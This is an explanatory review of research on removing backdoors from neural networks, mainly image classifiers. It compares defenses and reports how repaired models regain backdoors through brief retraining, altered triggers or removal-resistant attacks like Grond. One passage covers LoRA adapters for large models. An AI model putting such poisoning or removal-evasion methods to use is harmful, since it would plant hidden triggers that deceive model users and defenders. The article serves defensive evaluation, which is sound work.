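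Plain fine-tuning should remain practical on ImageNet-1K. BackdoorBench's 100 passes over 5% of the training set equal five passes over the whole set, while Schneider and colleagues trained their ImageNet-1K models for up to 90 full passes. Neural Cleanse scales much worse. It requires 10 trigger searches on CIFAR-10 but 1,000 on ImageNet-1K, where each search also involves larger images and often a larger network.

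Researchers prefer small datasets and single runs partly because experiments take a lot of computing time. Xu and colleagues' comparison of eight defenses and seven attacks on CIFAR-10 took 118 GPU-hours, even with networks that train quickly. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of verified baseline results, so that researchers don't have to repeat every old comparison when they introduce a new method.

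### Earlier repairs at ImageNet scale

Lukas and Kerschbaum reported successful repairs on ImageNet in 2023. Their defense freezes one copy of the backdoored model and trains another to represent images as differently from it as possible, while staying accurate on trusted images. D3 is similar, but it increases the distance between the models' weights instead of their internal representations.

One defense was tested against six data-poisoning attacks, including BadNets, WaNet and two designed to evade detection. Using 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, it reportedly repaired every model and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2%. On ImageNet-1K, 2.5% is about 32,000 images, or 32 per class. The 1% share of CIFAR-10 provides more images per class, at 50.

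Lukas and Kerschbaum report that their method did better than fine-tuning with weight decay, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse. The result needs an independent test because they developed the method. It still suggests that the failures Abad and colleagues observed on ImageNet-1K are not inevitable for removal defenses.

Neural Cleanse also failed differently depending on model size. On larger models, it often detected the backdoor but could not reconstruct the trigger accurately enough to repair the model. On smaller models, it often missed the backdoor but reconstructed the trigger well when it did detect one. A detection rate from CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to detection or trigger reconstruction on ImageNet.

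These repairs do not cover every attack possible at this scale. An attack by Schneider and colleagues lets the attacker choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as the target when the model is used. It needs only about two altered images per class. Related classes get similar triggers, so learning one trigger helps the network learn the others. Schneider and colleagues report that the attack withstands a range of popular defenses. It should be especially hard for Neural Cleanse to detect, since no single target class would stand out.

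## Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because ASR measures only how the model responds to the original trigger. A defended model can stop giving the attacker's label but keep most of the internal response that the attacker planted.

A defense can stop a backdoor from working without removing it. Suppose a neuron detects the trigger and adds 5 points to the score of the target class, which needs 3 extra points to win. If a defense weakens the neuron's connection to that class so that it adds only 2 points, the ASR falls to zero. But a small increase in one weight, or a slightly altered trigger that excites the neuron more strongly, would make the target class win again. In a model that was never poisoned, the neuron would add nothing, and the attacker would have to build the backdoor from scratch.

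Researchers can test whether part of the backdoor remains by slightly changing the defended model or the trigger and measuring the attack success rate again. They also need to test a model that was never poisoned as a control, because any network can learn a new backdoor from enough examples, and small image changes can fool most networks.

### Brief retraining brings most backdoors back

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took backdoored models that a defense had already repaired and briefly retrained them on ordinary images plus a few triggered ones. They used BackdoorBench's code and tested five defenses (ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF) against four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC).

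They also included a reference method, exact purification, which fine-tunes the victim model on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger. A real defender could not do this without knowing the trigger. The last row of the table shows PAM, the study's proposed countermeasure. Figures are ASRs in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning ratio, with calculated averages.

| Model | Average before retraining | Average after | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after |
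|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

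All five existing defenses look successful before retraining, but all five fail after it. The same retraining barely changes a model that was never poisoned, so the few triggered images it uses cannot have taught the backdoor from scratch. FST had the lowest attack success rate of the five before retraining but only the fourth lowest after it. Min and colleagues developed FST themselves, so they were reporting a weakness in their own earlier method.

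The ranking of the five defenses depends on the setting. FT-SAM regained the least ASR on ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and at a 10% poisoning ratio. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the study compared only FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF with PAM, FT-SAM regained the most and BTI-DBF the least. In one clear exception to the general failure, ANP's ASR on Blended rose only from 0.29% to 0.82% at a 1% poisoning ratio.

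The contrast with the clean model depends on a small sample size. Min and colleagues used five triggered images for BadNets on CIFAR-10, and they note that ten would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. In a benchmark that repeated the test with more images, newly learning the backdoor could therefore look like recovering it.

### Distance from the victim, and a countermeasure

To explain the recovery, Min and colleagues blended the weights of the victim, w₀, with those of the defended model, w₁:

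w(t) = (1 − t) w₀ + t w₁

The blend is the defended model at t = 1 and the victim model at t = 0. For most defenses, the blend's attack success rate (ASR) tended to pass 20% once the victim's share exceeded half. With exact purification, the ASR stayed low until the victim's share exceeded 80%. The paper concludes that existing defenses stop too early, when the ASR is low but the backdoored weights are still close along this line.

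Path-aware minimization (PAM) tries to move the model further away. The defender first uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct a likely trigger, adds it to clean images and keeps the correct labels. PAM then minimizes the average, over these images and ordinary clean ones, of

ℓ(x, y; w + ρ (w₀ − w)/‖w₀ − w‖)

Each update takes a temporary step of size ρ back toward the victim model, where the backdoor is stronger. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. FT-SAM also takes a temporary step before computing its gradient, but in the direction that most increases the loss. The direction seems to matter, because when Min and colleagues combined the same reconstructed triggers with an FT-SAM-style step, retraining brought the ASR back to at least 92% on all four attacks.

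PAM's average ASR after retraining was between 3.7% and 5.0% in the four CIFAR-10 settings with 5% and 10% poisoning. It was 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's text gives an average below 4.5% on all three datasets, which its Tiny ImageNet result contradicts. PAM lowered average clean accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, and by 4.9 points on Tiny ImageNet.

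The ASR after retraining depends heavily on the step size ρ. Against Blended, it was 33.29% at ρ = 0.1 and 2.69% at ρ = 0.5. As with NAD's β, the CIFAR-10 experiments used different values of ρ for different attacks, which is unrealistic. A defender could instead follow Min and colleagues' suggestion to choose ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed limit, such as 92%.

### Altering the trigger instead of the model

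An attacker who cannot change the defended model may still be able to change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for one small alteration that would make the backdoor work again when added to all triggered images. They tested six defenses against seven attacks, using PreAct-ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning ratio. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, Input-Aware, LF, SSBA, WaNet and Trojan, whose trigger the attacker designs to excite chosen neurons.

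The table gives average ASRs in percent. In the third column the attacker can see the defended model's weights, and in the fourth they see only the scores it returns.

| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights visible | Altered trigger, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | Not given | 85.00 | 56.98 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
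| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 |

I-BAU held up best when the weights were visible, and SAU held up best when they were not. Neural Cleanse and NAD are harder to judge because they had already failed to remove several backdoors.

The top row considerably weakens the study's conclusion. When the same search could use the model's weights, it reached an 85.00% ASR on never-poisoned models, so most of the success on defended models could come from ordinary vulnerability to small image changes. I-BAU's models were no easier to fool than clean ones. When the search could use only the model's scores, SAU, FST and NAD had lower ASRs than the clean models.

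The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet. With access to the weights, the search reached 71.04% on defended models and 39.76% on clean ones. With access only to scores, it reached 40.81% on defended models and 14.02% on clean ones.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for the backdoor inside the network. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares how the neurons most involved in the backdoor respond to triggered images in different models. For each layer, s is the defended model's similarity to the victim, and c is a clean model's similarity to the victim. The coefficient averages (s − c)/(1 − c) over all layers, so the victim scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. A layer with s = 0.8 and c = 0.4 contributes 0.67 to the average.

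SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low coefficients, while FST had a high one. FST resets the final layer, which probably disconnects the backdoor's internal response without erasing it. For most attacks, higher coefficients accompanied higher ASRs under the altered trigger. But a low coefficient does not guarantee that a model will resist retraining. In the retraining test, I-BAU's ASR rose back to 98.3% and FT-SAM's to 87.3%.

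The study's countermeasure, which adds random noise to every input while the model is in use, worked poorly. For FT-SAM, weak noise left clean accuracy at 92.13% and the altered trigger's ASR at 90.89%. The strongest noise cut clean accuracy to 70.12%, but the ASR was still 74.57%.

### How much access do the tests assume?

In many deployments, an attacker would not have what these tests require. The retraining test requires retraining the defended model on triggered images. An attacker can rarely do this to a model in use, although a user who later adapts the model to a new task might train it on data that includes a few of the attacker's images.

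When the search for an altered trigger used only the model's scores, it could make up to 10,000 queries per image. An operator could make this search harder by limiting queries or returning only the predicted label.

Attackers can also prepare the altered trigger on other models. Zhu, Liang and Wu applied one group of defenses to backdoored models, found an altered trigger that worked on them, and tried it on models repaired by other defenses. Its average ASR was 80.55% against SAU and 70.33% against FST. They report 84.77% against FT-SAM, but all seven FT-SAM results are identical to I-BAU's results in the test where the attacker could see the model's weights. One set is presumably a copying error, so the FT-SAM figure is unreliable.

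Min and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a small network learned a separate alteration for each image. The ASR rose by 66.13 points on average, but only reached 32.1% when the alteration came from a model repaired by a different defense. The attack requires the defended model's weights, because the small network learns from a retrained copy of that model, although the paper describes the attack as needing only queries. The small network was also trained not to fool an exactly purified model, which helps explain why it had so little effect on clean models.

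The objection about access therefore applies mainly when these tests are used to predict real attacks. The retraining test is still useful for measuring what a defense leaves behind. If a defended model regains the backdoor from a few images but a never-poisoned model does not learn it from them, the defended model has kept something from the attack, whether or not anyone can exploit it.

### Newer defenses under the same tests

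In their 2025 paper on IMS, Dunnett and colleagues repeated the altered-trigger test using scores only. They used GTSRB and 100 clean images per class. SAU resisted best, while IMS and FT-SAM were about equally vulnerable. The ASR for IMS stayed below 50% in half of the scenarios. The three defenses classified similar numbers of the altered images correctly, so SAU's advantage was in avoiding the target class rather than restoring the right label.

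*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* ran both of Min and colleagues' tests on a vision transformer in 2026. Its own method, BI-BAU, had an average ASR of 12.48% after retraining, close to the 10.04% of an idealized form of unlearning, and 5.75% in the query-based test. PAM came next, holding up against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware but not reliably against Refool, SIG or Narcissus. The remaining defenses failed, which supports PAM's advantage over older methods.

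The problem extends beyond image classifiers. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found that the attack success rate of repaired LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a large model, rose from 0% to 100% after one pass over five poisoned examples.

### Attacks designed to survive removal

An attacker can also prepare for the defense before releasing the model, as in the pruning-aware attack of 2018. Abad and colleagues criticize defense papers for neglecting attackers who know the defense. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) compares nine removal defenses on twelve earlier attacks and a new one, Grond.

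In Grond, the attacker controls training, uses a faint trigger related to the target class's features, and repeatedly suppresses the neurons that stand out as part of the backdoor. This spreads the backdoor across many neurons, which undermines defenses that look for a few unusual ones.

The table shows ASRs after defense for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% ratio. Before any defense, Grond's ASR was 98.04%.

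| Defense | Average over 12 earlier attacks (calculated) | Highest of the 12 | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 5.4% | 24.0% | 80.1% |
| ANP | 15.8% | 67.7% | 94.0% |
| RNP | 22.7% | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| CLP | 22.7% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
| I-BAU | 28.4% | 100% | 93.9% |
| FST | 30.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 38.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| FT | 42.7% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| FP | 56.3% | 100% | 99.7% |

Against Grond, FT-SAM stays first, but ANP falls from second to fifth and FST from sixth to last. These changes matter less than the fact that all nine defenses fail. Even after FT-SAM, the attack succeeds on four out of five triggered images.

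Another experiment links FT-SAM's failure to the suppression of prominent neurons. On a different network, InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.37% when the attacker used the same kind of trigger without suppression. With suppression, the ASR after FT-SAM was 92.02%. This fits FT-SAM's reliance on large weights, which Grond is designed to avoid.

The best defense can change with the dataset. Against Grond, FT-SAM had a lower ASR on GTSRB (71.84%) than I-BAU and CLP. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, I-BAU had the lowest ASR at 87.75%, compared with 95.05% for FT-SAM. Against the eight earlier attacks tested on that subset, FT-SAM and I-BAU had nearly the same average ASR, about 33% (calculated). FT-SAM reduced five of the attacks below 3% but left three above 75%, while I-BAU's results were more evenly spread.

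Xu, Koffas and colleagues did not test SAU or PAM, so their results do not show how well those methods work against Grond. Grond also does not represent every attacker, since someone who can only poison a dataset could not suppress neurons during training.

### The missing column

A benchmark could add an attack like Grond as another row in its tables, but it would need a new column to measure how much of a backdoor remains after a defense. This column would report the ASR after a fixed retraining test, minus the ASR of an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, after the same test. In the CIFAR-10 results above, this difference is 1.8 points for PAM, 81.2 for ANP and 95.6 for I-BAU (calculated).

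A benchmark that adds an altered-trigger test would need to report it in its own column, because averaging it with the retraining test would hide results like I-BAU's. I-BAU has the worst result of the existing defenses after retraining, but when an attacker who can see the model's weights alters the trigger, its difference from a clean model is −0.2 points.

BackdoorBench already saves each victim and its triggered images, so it would mainly need to add the twins and the tests. The benchmark would have to fix the number of triggered images, the amount of retraining and the size of the trigger change in advance. It should also report the twin's ASR beside the difference, so readers can see whether the test was mild enough to leave a clean model unaffected.
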